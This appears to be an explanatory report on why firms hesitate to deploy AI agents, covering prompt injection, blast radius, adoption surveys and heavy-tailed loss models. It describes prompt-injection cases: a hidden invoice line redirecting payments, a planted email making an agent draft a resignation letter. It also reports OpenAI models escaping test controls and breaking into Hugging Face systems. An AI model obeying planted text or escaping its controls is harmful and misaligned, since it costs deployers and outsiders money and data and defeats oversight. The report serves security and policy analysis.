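# Why developers and companies hesitate to deploy AI agents: unbounded risk, the capability-control trade-off and security assurance

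## The claim that weak security holds back AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools and takes several steps towards a goal with little human intervention. Since early 2025, researchers, government officials and security companies have argued that weak security is slowing the spread of agents, because organisations will not trust their data or money to a system that an outsider can hijack. Some who accept the claim say a company cannot tell in advance how much a hijacked agent might cost it. Others say the safeguards that would limit the cost also take away what made the agent useful.

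### From chatbot to agent

Suppose an accounts department pays its suppliers from invoices sent by email. A clerk using a chatbot pastes in an invoice, asks for the amount and the due date, reads the answer and makes the payment. An agent opens the mailbox, finds the invoice, checks it against the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account, sends the payment and files the record, and the clerk may not see any of this until the end of the week.

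Official definitions are similar. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. The same model can be used in both a chatbot and an agent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, says in its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that the difference between the two is the capacity to act autonomously.

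People see less of what an AI agent does than of what a chatbot does. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that a chatbot's user must read each answer to get any value from it, so using the chatbot already involves overseeing it. An agent's user saves time by not reading its output. A chatbot's input comes from its user, while an agent keeps collecting text from emails, web pages and files as it works. Some agents also store notes for later sessions or pass their output to other agents, so a bad input can still have effects after the task in which it arrived has ended.

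### Permissions, blast radius and prompt injection

An agent's permissions are the data it may read, the records it may change and the tools it may use. The deployer sets them. The deployer is the organisation or team that puts the agent to work and bears the consequences, whether it built or bought the agent. The invoice agent needs to read the mailbox, the purchase orders and the supplier records, and it needs a way to start a payment.

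An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose with that access. For the invoice agent, this includes the contents of the mailbox, the prices each supplier charges and whatever money the bank will release on the agent's order. The blast radius shrinks if the agent may only prepare payments for a clerk to send, and grows if it may also edit suppliers' bank details. Hayum and colleagues stress that two agents running on the same model can therefore carry radically different risks. The risk depends largely on whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether the deployer has isolated it from sensitive systems, and whether anyone can undo its actions, since a completed transfer is much harder to reverse than a draft email.

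A hijacked agent is also not easy to contain. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can reach many tools and connected services.

Such a hijacking usually happens through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose a stranger emails a company's accounts department an invoice with a line of white text on the white page, ordering that all open bills be paid to a new bank account. A clerk would not see the line, but an agent would receive it with the rest of the document and might act on it. The attacker needs only the department's email address, not a password or access to the company's network.

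Prompt injection predates the AI agents it now threatens. *Protect Your Prompts*, an article from the security vendor Tanium, traces its first publicity to 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside disrupted a translation task with one sentence telling the model to ignore its directions and print a joke instead. The researcher Simon Willison named the attack the next day. A successful injection then produced only a silly translation, but the same attack on an agent with a payment tool can lose real money.

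Engineers have fixed the underlying weakness in other systems. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how the phone system ended this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. SQL injection is a similar flaw, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers prevent it by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command.

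A language model has no separate channel for data, so the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email into one prompt. The model processes that prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the most likely next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to the lack of any built-in distinction between data and instructions inside the model. Developers can make attacks less likely to work by training a model to prioritise its user's instructions or by labelling outside text as untrusted, but David C doubts that anyone will ever solve the problem completely. He advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can use every tool the agent can call. If so, the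 agent's permissions determine how much harm an attack can do.

### Who decides on a deployment

Several parties influence the decision to deploy an agent, and the outcome affects them differently. The developer, which may be an AI company, a software vendor or an in-house team, decides which tools the agent can connect to and which safeguards come with it. The business unit, here the accounts department, wants to save its clerks time. The security team examines what the agent can access and who can send text to it. Legal staff want to know who pays if money is misdirected, and which rules on payments and personal data apply. An insurer may also influence the decision through the price and terms of cover. Because the accounts department gets the credit if the agent works, while the security team has to answer for the breach if someone hijacks it, one part of a company can be eager to deploy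 the agent while another is reluctant.

David C wants security teams and risk owners to understand that prompt injection leaves a residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place and which no product will remove. Somebody in the organisation then has to accept that risk or reject the agent.

Government guidance can influence these conversations even when it isn't binding. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to affect purchasing requirements, vendor checks and possibly what supervisors expect in regulated industries. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, add that a published NIST standard is likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits and to enter insurers' underwriting criteria. Companies therefore have good reason to try to influence what NIST writes, and this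 may affect what they have told it.

### From a remark to a government inquiry

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, made the boldest version of the claim at the Paris AI Security Forum in February 2025, when he called prompt injection "the single blocker to a widespread adoption" of agents. According to Tanium, he reasoned that nobody would use an agent that usually works well but sometimes uploads a company's private financial statements to the public internet. He added that researchers did not yet know how to fix the problem, though they were making progress.

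Kolter made the remark in a fireside chat, and it is an expert's judgement about how buyers will behave. He expected companies to wait for a fix before adopting agents. Tanium's article also quotes Apostol Vassilev, a NIST specialist in attacks on AI, who expected companies to go ahead with adoption and attacks to follow. Vassilev thought attacks were still few because companies had not yet deployed agents in earnest, and that they would multiply once mass deployment came.

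Events since then look more like Vassilev's version. Hayum and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a platform for agents that act continually on a user's behalf, which took off in late January 2026 and quickly became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. They also describe the agents running on it as often insecure and unreliable. CIO Dive reported that many companies, too, had adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or planning how to deal with them. The statement that no one will use a leaky agent is therefore false if taken literally, but weak security may still delay or shrink the deployments in which the most is at stake.

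The US government took up a similar claim in January 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that evaluates AI systems, published a request for information on 8 January and gave developers, deployers and security researchers until 9 March to reply. CAISI warned in the background section that security problems may make agents less reliable and less useful, and so delay wide adoption. In question 1(c), it asked to what extent security threats were creating barriers to wider adoption or use.

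The request had some weaknesses as a test of the claim. NIST's announcement of 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, partly answered the question eight weeks before comments closed by stating that the security challenges "hinder adoption today". The request also defined security broadly. Alongside prompt injection and tampered models, it included the risk that a model nobody has attacked will pursue the wrong objective. Many deployers would class that as a problem of reliability, meaning how consistently an agent does its task correctly when not under attack. CAISI also left question 1(c) out of the nine questions it asked respondents to prioritise if they were short of time.

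Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 organisations and individuals on the docket, and Wallsten and Oh Lam treat a little over 80 of the comments as substantive. NIST published its own account in May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel security problems and that concern about these problems is a barrier to adoption. They also widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and promote standards.

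Wide agreement that weak security is a barrier does not establish how large the barrier is, or whether cost or poor reliability is a larger one. The filers that Wallsten and Oh Lam list include the model developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, consultancies, trade associations, think tanks and university researchers. Many of them sell a remedy, which gives them a commercial interest in the claim. Okta, which sells identity management, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposes a naming service for agents anchored in domains. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, favours a particular method of isolating agents from the machines they run on. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST adopts could give its sponsor a lasting advantage.

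Trade associations had a different interest. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and two banking groups pressed for guidance that leaves firms free to choose their own methods. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) was among those asking for voluntary guidance. Such groups often warn against onerous AI rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They benefit from presenting security as an obstacle to adoption, because the government's task then becomes assisting deployment. The claim may still be true, but the comments in the docket come from interested parties, and firms that would mainly bear the losses, such as JPMorgan Chase, are a minority among the better-known commenters.

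Several of the substantive filings did not address the adoption question. By Wallsten and Oh Lam's index, OpenAI's comment covered questions 1(a), 1(d) and 1(e) but not 1(c), and Perplexity's was much the same. CNAS answered it firmly, with Hayum and colleagues writing that the barrier to unlocking the economic value of agents is increasingly "not capability but security". They expect less reluctance where every input comes from trusted people and more where strangers can put text in front of the agent. The invoice agent is in the second group, because anyone can send an invoice. They support their claim with harms that could happen, such as a hospital agent leaking patient records or a purchasing agent accepting grossly inflated prices, but do not cite companies that considered an agent and refused it. They also allow for the opposite danger, that adoption continues unchecked until a serious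 breach forces a correction. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale AI risks, wrote in the same docket of "rapidly accelerating agentic deployment" (Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*), which is hard to reconcile with any barrier that stops adoption outright.

CAISI's second inquiry was more open. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, released in February 2026, invited organisations in healthcare, financial services and education to virtual workshops in April. Applicants had to describe, in a page or less, what was impeding adoption in their own organisation for one or more common uses. CAISI wanted to hear about both successful and failed projects and did not limit the answers to security, so a hospital could name cost or poor integration with its records system. That makes the sessions a fairer way to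 compare barriers than the January request. The notice, last updated on 9 April, records only that staff were reviewing submissions, so for now the comparison has to rely on surveys of deployers.

Official advice has also become a reason for restraint. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), whose cyber security centre was one of the six, summarises the advice as deploying agents incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks. For example, an accounts department that lets its agent read invoices but not pay them roughly follows this advice.

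### Two explanations

The first explanation is unbounded risk, meaning exposure to a loss for which the deployer cannot state a credible upper limit in advance. If the invoice agent were certain to misdirect no more than $20,000 a year, an accounts manager could weigh that sum against the wages saved and decide. On this explanation, nobody can give the manager such a figure, so the manager delays deployment or decides against it. An attacker chooses what the planted text tells the agent to do, the agent can reach the mailbox and the supplier records as well as the bank, and a leak of other companies' data may lead to claims whose size no one can estimate beforehand.

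The second explanation is the capability-control trade-off, in which a safeguard that restricts an agent's autonomy, tools, data or goals also makes the agent less useful. Here the deployer knows how to limit the damage an agent could do, but hesitates because the limits remove too much of its usefulness. If the agent may not open email from unknown senders, new suppliers go unpaid. If a clerk must approve every payment, the clerk is back to reading invoices. If the agent loses the payment tool, it can sort the post but can't pay anyone. Each restriction reduces the possible damage but leaves staff with some of the work the company had hoped to save, and once the security team is satisfied, the accounts department may see little reason to deploy the agent.

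## What counts as hesitancy: refusing, delaying and narrowing a deployment

Both explanations rest on the premise that companies are holding back from agents, although many of the same companies already run them. A company can do both, because hesitancy means refusing, delaying or narrowing an available deployment that the deployer expects to bring some benefit.

### The three forms

Suppose the accounts department has tested its invoice agent and found that it works. If the company then decides not to use the agent, it has refused the deployment. If the agent was due to start in March but starts in July because a security review overran, the company has delayed the deployment. If the agent starts on time but can only prepare payments for a clerk to send, the company has narrowed the deployment. Narrowing means giving an agent less autonomy, fewer tools or less data than it could use.

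"Benefit" in this definition means the work the agent would save, before subtracting possible losses. If it meant net benefit, a company that turned the agent down for fear of a misdirected payment would not count as hesitant, because it expects to lose overall. Hesitancy in this sense is not necessarily a mistake, and a company may well be right to refuse an agent that can empty its bank account.

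One form of hesitancy often leads to another. A four-month review may end with the security team removing the payment tool, and a delay with no end date is a refusal in practice. But counts of agents in use leave out refused agents and include narrowed ones as successful adoptions. High adoption figures are therefore good evidence against widespread refusal but almost no evidence against widespread narrowing.

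### Lack of interest, failed pilots and staged rollouts

Some companies have no agents because they see no use for them. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint on whether security teams use agents for defense. A quarter did, 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption in the next one to two years, and 20% had no plans. Palmer describes the majority as reluctant, but only teams that expect an agent to help and still hold off are hesitant. A team running a pilot is already trying the technology, and a team without plans may not be interested. One respondent said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow", which sounds more like doubt about the benefit than hesitancy.

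A company that drops an agent because it failed its pilot is not hesitating. If an invoice agent misreads one amount in ten, the company has no working agent to give up. Rollbacks after launch are harder to classify. KESQ's *69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of more than 500 financial services leaders by the messaging company Sinch. It found that 61% of their organisations had gone live with agents that communicate with customers, and that nearly seven in ten of those had pulled them back at least once. These companies did not hesitate to launch, and their rollbacks count as hesitancy only if they could repair the agent but leave it switched off or bring it back with fewer powers. A high rollback rate does not necessarily mean more fear, either. Sinch found the highest rates among the organisations with the most governance,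 and KESQ suggests that a low rate may be a sign of poor monitoring.

A staged rollout can look like delay from outside. More than 1,400 employees of the bank BNY completed 40-hour training courses in 2025. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* describes how the bank launched AI "digital employees" only after this groundwork. More than one in three of its staff have now built an agent. BNY's head of applied AI, Michael Demissie, said the technology already worked and getting people to embrace it was harder. If he is right, launching earlier would have brought little benefit, because few employees would have used the agents.

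In a staged rollout, the deployer knows what has to happen before the next stage begins. An accounts department might decide that its agent can pay known suppliers once it has prepared 1,000 payments without a mistake. If the agent does so and the company still withholds the payment tool, the rollout has become a narrowed deployment. A company that follows the six cybersecurity agencies' advice to deploy agents incrementally may be hesitant or may be partway through a plan, and survey data on only what its agents do today can't show which.

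### A bank that cut its testers and a firm that overruled its security team

Axos Bank gave 300 employees access to an AI agent and later cut the group to between five and seven. Kevin Hearn, who heads consumer bank development at Axos, told a conference in New York that he had handed out the agent without a specific goal and got "300 different results" (Shittu, 2026, *Enterprises Contain AI Agents to Balance Risk, Reward*). Some employees wrote code with it, others used it to fix code, and others struggled to prompt it, so the quality of the code varied. The small team now refines each agent with the people who will use it, and the bank then rolls out the finished version more widely.

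Axos cut its testers from 300 to a handful because it was replacing a badly designed pilot with a staged rollout, so the cut wasn't hesitancy. But the bank has narrowed its agents in another way. It started with internal uses, and Hearn said its AI has no access to the outside world. An agent without that access cannot answer a customer's email or pay a supplier.

According to American Banker's *How Citi, Citizens, TD deploy AI agents without upsetting humans*, Citi has given agents to its 40,000 developers for tasks such as code reviews, which are deterministic and easy to test. Citi's deployment is far larger than Axos's, but it is also limited to work in which mistakes are easy to catch, so headcount is a poor measure of hesitancy. The payments company Netevia is a clear case of delay. Shittu quotes its chief executive, Vlad Sadovskiy, as saying that others already offered technology for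 agents to make payments, but that he would not risk people's money on it and thought real adoption was about a year away.

The other hard case is a firm that deploys an agent against its security team's advice. Sapio Research surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision makers for *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026), a study by TrendAI, a business of the security company Trend Micro. According to Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described their concerns as "extreme" but said their organisation overrode those concerns to keep up with competitors and internal demand.

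Hesitancy describes what the deployer does, so such a firm is not hesitant, however worried its staff are. If the accounts department launches the invoice agent with full access while the security chief objects, the company has not refused, delayed or narrowed the deployment. If the company responds to the objection by requiring a clerk's approval for payments above $5,000, it has narrowed the deployment. The 67% therefore measures pressure on the people who approve AI. It covers AI in general and does not show how often they gave way.

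Trend Micro also warns that rollouts imposed from above lead to workarounds and to "shadow" AI, tools that staff use without permission. With shadow AI, a company may formally refuse agents while one of its teams runs them, which is the reverse of the second hard case. The company is then hesitant although the team is not, and a survey of senior managers would probably record only the refusal.

### How common each form is

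*The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026), a paper by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), has the most detailed figures on all three forms of hesitancy. Protegrity, which sells data protection, commissioned the study, and EMA surveyed 152 IT and security leaders for it in April 2026.

Refusal was rare, with only two leaders (1.3%) saying that risk or compliance concerns had paused their organisation's AI initiatives. The other answers ranged from building prototypes to running autonomous agents. None described a company with no AI work, so a company that had turned agents down from the start would not appear in the results. The question also covered an organisation's AI work as a whole, so a company that runs ten agents and has refused an eleventh would correctly answer that it is scaling up.

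EMA asked leaders whether data security or compliance reviews had delayed moving AI projects into production, and 82.9% agreed or strongly agreed. Of these 126 leaders, a third reported delays of days or weeks, 37.3% reported one to three months, and 29.4% reported four months or more. Across the whole sample, about 55% reported delays of at least a month, and 24% reported delays of at least four months.

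The 82.9% figure overstates hesitancy about agents because the question covered AI projects of every kind. Companies also review most new software before it touches sensitive data, so a few weeks of checks may be routine. Longer delays are stronger evidence of hesitancy. They are easy to understand, since in 47.4% of the organisations AI deployments are approved by the chief information security officer, who has to answer for any breach.

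EMA asked leaders whether their organisation had deployed agents in a "diminished" state, with restricted utility, because of security concerns. Some 42.8% said this happened frequently on high-value projects and another 38.8% said it happened occasionally, a total of 81.6%. Another 16.4% answered "rarely", and 2% had not yet tried to deploy agents with access to their systems. No option exactly fitted leaders whose agents had never been restricted, and "occasionally" could mean one disabled tool on one agent. The 42.8% is therefore the safer measure of narrowing, because it counts only leaders who reported frequent restrictions on high-value projects.

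Two other security vendors published large totals by adding different responses together. Apono (2026), which sells access-control software, announced in February that 98% of respondents had slowed agentic AI projects, added review steps or reduced their scope because of security and data concerns. But 77% of respondents reported only moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, while 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope. A company could count toward the 98% if it had only added one meeting with its security team.

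Aikido, which sells security tools to software developers, found that 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects over the past year. ITPro's headline, *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects*, describes all of these as halts, although the 76% would also include a company that only removed an agent's access to one database. The survey is not limited to agents, and ITPro gives neither its date nor its sample size. The share rose to 98% among teams that release software several times a day. Those teams have more projects that can go wrong and are plainly not avoiding AI, so restriction seems to accompany heavy use among them.

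### The fall from 75% to 56% in VentureBeat's surveys

These surveys each describe a single moment, but VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeats its survey on agents. Its latest results suggest that companies became more cautious over the summer of 2026. The survey asked whether companies let agents change live software or systems after automated tests alone, with no human approval. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents already allowed some such changes or were building towards them within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

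The two waves are only partly comparable because different people answered each time, and they were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on AI purchases, against 44% in July. Plumb checked whether this difference explained the fall and found an even larger drop among final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. That check accounts for seniority, but the two groups could still differ in industry, company size or experience with agents.

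Other results from the same surveys changed sharply from month to month, which a change in respondents could explain at least as well as a change in the market. The share of organisations using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August, and few products double their share of large companies in a month. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organisations that fully trust automated evaluations nearly tripled between June and July.

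July also looks like a high point. In an earlier VentureBeat wave, reported by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds allowed or were working towards allowing changes without human approval, though that figure may cover a slightly different group of companies. The August figure is about ten points below that wave, compared with 19 points below July. The August survey had 140 respondents, or roughly 118 without the 16% whose organisations do not deploy autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

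The fall is therefore weak evidence that companies pulled back that summer, but the August levels are more useful. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk ones make changes without review, 24% were building towards it, and 42% meant to keep a person in charge of approval. Keeping that approval step counts as narrowing if the 42% expect that agents would be more useful without it. They may have reasons other than security. Among respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% had seen an agent or other AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. A company with that experience has reason to keep human approval even if it never expects an attack.

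### Fast adoption and limited autonomy

Companies expect to use agents more than they do now, so a survey of their expectations can seem to show no hesitancy at all. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 report on AI in the enterprise, and 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. These respondents work on their companies' AI programmes. Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*, which dates the survey to late 2025, notes that actual use of agents was lower. Only 21% of respondents said their companies had a mature system for governing agents, and only a quarter of the organisations had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into production.

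Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence of adoption. Caylent, which builds systems on Amazon's cloud, commissioned the research firm Censuswide to survey 200 senior leaders at American and Canadian companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these leaders, 59.5% said their organisations already ran agents autonomously in production. Every respondent was exploring agents for engineering or cloud operations, so the survey excludes companies that had no interest in agents or had refused them altogether.

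RCPmag's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* divides the 59.5% into 36% whose agents work within defined guardrails and 23.5% whose agents are broadly deployed across engineering and operations. Caylent also asked how an agent should respond when a live system breaks. Only 8.5% preferred to let it resolve the incident alone and have people review it afterwards, while 30.5% wanted it to alert people and leave the repair to them. Many companies that call their agents autonomous evidently still want to decide what the agents do in an emergency.

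EMA's autonomy figures are similar. In its sample, 19.7% said their agents plan and carry out multi-step work independently, 49.3% let agents act within scopes approved in advance, 27% require a person to approve every action, and 3.9% have only chatbots or informational assistants. Steffen reads this as a failure of governance that keeps agents below their potential. These figures alone don't establish that, because an approved scope may be all a task requires. An invoice agent, for example, needs to pay bills but doesn't need to rewrite the company's website. Steffen's conclusion holds only for companies that also reported cutting their agents back for security reasons.

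Managers in other surveys also reported supervising agents closely. In research by the monitoring company Dynatrace, people verified 69% of agents' decisions, and only 13% of organisations relied exclusively on fully autonomous agents. Half of the organisations had agents in production for limited use cases, and another 44% had adopted them broadly within selected departments, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026). In a July 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by the software company Workato and Amazon Web Services, 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025).

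What companies do may still differ from what their managers report. If a clerk approves the invoice agent's two-hundredth payment of the day without reading it, a manager will count the payment as verified by a person, although the agent effectively made the decision. Records of agents at work could settle how much autonomy people grant them, if the records show which actions an agent took without approval and how often a person changed or rejected its proposals. Platform figures often measure something else, such as growth in use. ITPro's *Want to deliver a successful agentic AI project?* reports that Databricks, which sells data and AI software, recorded a 327% increase over a year in workflows that combine several agents. However, a workflow of five agents may have less freedom than a single agent with a payment tool.

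Accounts of particular deployments come closer to showing what companies do, and they mostly describe agents with firm limits. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) looks at agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for grid planning, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. DBS Bank links 70 to 80 specialised agents in a chain to help draft credit memos, and its staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica cautions that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. These sources may exaggerate how well the agents work, though companies have less reason to invent the limits.

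Several large US banks that already depend on AI agents have reportedly restricted them in response to new security fears. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered such an incident by November, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. But unnamed sources told reporters that banks were limiting how long their agents may run, keeping passwords out of their reach and separating them from critical systems. One source described a chilling effect on the adoption of the newest models, which suggests some delay as well. All the major US banks still use agents, in areas that include payments and wealth management.

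Narrowing is the form of hesitancy that this evidence best supports. Managers report it, companies describe limits on their working agents, and banks' response to a scare also shows it. It is compatible with the high adoption figures from Deloitte and Caylent. Delays of a month or more are also common, though some of that time is ordinary review. Refusal looks rare among companies already working with AI, but it may be more common among companies that never started and in individual high-stakes tasks, which surveys of whole organisations tend to miss.

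## Unbounded risk: losses with no ceiling that can be stated in advance

A company that removes the payment tool from its invoice agent gives up some of the labour savings it hoped for in order to avoid a possible loss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the loss could be. According to the unbounded-risk explanation, the company holds back because nobody can state a credible ceiling on that loss in advance.

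### Four problems under one name

A ceiling is credible only if the deployer can give a good reason why the loss will stay below it even if an attack succeeds. One good reason, at least for stolen money, is that the bank refuses to release more than $20,000 a day on the agent's orders. Six months without an incident isn't enough, because it's possible that nobody has tried an attack yet. The company must also be able to survive a loss as large as the ceiling, so it doesn't help an accounts manager to know that the company can't lose more than everything it owns.

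Whether a risk is unbounded in this sense depends partly on what the deployer knows. If two companies run identical agents with identical access, only one may be able to state a ceiling on its losses, because it has checked what its agent can reach.

People also use the phrase "unbounded risk" for three other problems. The first is that the probability of a loss may be unknown. An accounts manager might know that an attack can cost at most $20,000 but not know whether to expect one a week or one a decade.

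The same failure may also strike many companies at once, because thousands of them run their agents on the same few models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who fears a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The accounts department loses the same amount whether the failure hits one company or a thousand, but an insurer that covers all of them could go bankrupt.

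Finally, it may be unclear who has to pay. If an agent misdirects a payment, the company may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the company configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, considers such disputes likely. The victim may also not be a customer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the two companies had no contract covering the damage. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed, according to CSIS.

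Unbounded risk, as defined here, means only that losses have no ceiling that can be stated in advance. Uncertainty about how often losses will occur, or who will pay for them, needs different remedies. A spending limit, for example, caps losses from theft but doesn't resolve either uncertainty.

### How an average loss can be infinite

A loss can have no ceiling and still be easy to plan for, provided that large losses are rare enough. The Pareto distribution, a standard model of rare but very large losses, makes this precise. If every incident costs at least m, the chance that an incident costs more than x is

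P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose α is 1 and the smallest loss is $10,000. One incident in ten then costs more than $100,000, one in 100 costs more than $1 million, and one in 1,000 costs more than $10 million. A smaller α makes huge losses more common, which statisticians call a heavier tail.

If α is greater than 1, the average loss is αm / (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. With α = 1 again, incidents that cost between $10,000 and $100,000 contribute about $23,000 to the average. Those that cost between $100,000 and $1 million are ten times as expensive but a tenth as common, so they contribute another $23,000. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, and there is no last range, so the total is infinite. A company that estimated the average from its own past losses would see the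 estimate jump each time a loss exceeded all earlier ones.

The smallest loss in the table is $10,000. A cap is the most the company pays, however much damage the agent does.

| α | Chance that an incident costs over $1 million | Average loss with a $1 million cap | Average loss with a $10 million cap | Average loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | $19,900 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 1% | $56,000 | $79,000 | infinite |
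| 0.5 | 10% | $190,000 | $622,000 | infinite |

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, they have no ceiling, but the average is only $20,000 and a cap barely changes it. The lack of a ceiling is therefore a serious problem only if the tail is heavy, which is hard for a deployer to find out. With α = 1, there is an 82% chance that none of a company's first 20 incidents exceeds $1 million, so the risk would probably look mild from its records. Nobody knows whether losses from AI agents follow a Pareto distribution, because few incidents have a published cost.

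### What limits a company's own loss

A real company's average loss is finite because the company cannot pay out more than it owns. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose only what they invested. The damage to everyone else may exceed these limits.

That cap may still be too high to settle the decision. Suppose a company worth $10 million expects its invoice agent to save $100,000 a year and to suffer one successful attack every five years. If α is 1, attacks cost about $16,000 a year on average and the agent is well worth having, but if α is 0.5, they cost about $124,000 a year and the company should refuse it. A manager who doesn't know α can't tell whether to deploy the agent.

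A lower ceiling removes the difficulty. If the company can limit the loss from any one attack to $400,000, attacks cost it at most $80,000 a year on average, however the largest losses would otherwise be distributed. The manager still needs a rough idea of how often attacks succeed, but no longer needs to know anything about catastrophes. This is the best argument for taking unbounded risk seriously as an explanation for companies' hesitation, because a credible ceiling can let them calculate a risk that they otherwise could not.

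Limited liability can also make owners less careful. If an attack is large enough to ruin the company, any further damage falls on its suppliers and customers, not its owners. A company close to bankruptcy may therefore deploy an agent that a richer competitor would reject as too risky.

Contracts can cap a loss too, but most often they cap the AI developer's loss. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that paid $30,000 over that period could recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI after a $2 million theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and some other providers agree to cover customers against intellectual property claims, but CSIS notes that this protection does not extend to harms such as fraud, cyberattacks or regulatory penalties. A deployer can write a similar cap into contracts with its own customers, but that cap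 does not limit claims from people who have no contract with it.

Permissions are the limit a deployer controls most. If the bank will release only $20,000 a day to suppliers the company already knows, a hijacked agent can't empty the account overnight. The total loss still depends on how long the theft goes unnoticed, since 22 working days at the limit would cost $440,000. The bank's limit also doesn't prevent leaks from the mailbox. To cap the cost of a leak, the company has to deny the agent access to confidential files.

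### The first premise: nobody can rule out an attack

The argument that unbounded risk causes hesitancy has three premises: nobody can rule out a successful attack on an agent, an agent's access makes the possible damage open-ended, and companies avoid open-ended losses. If all three are true, companies will refuse, delay or narrow deployments that give agents broad access.

In a post about protecting the agent in its Atlas web browser, OpenAI itself described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. It added that the nature of the attack makes it difficult to offer guarantees that hold every time. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that found new ways to hijack the agent. In one test, the agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to write the user's resignation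 letter to the chief executive.

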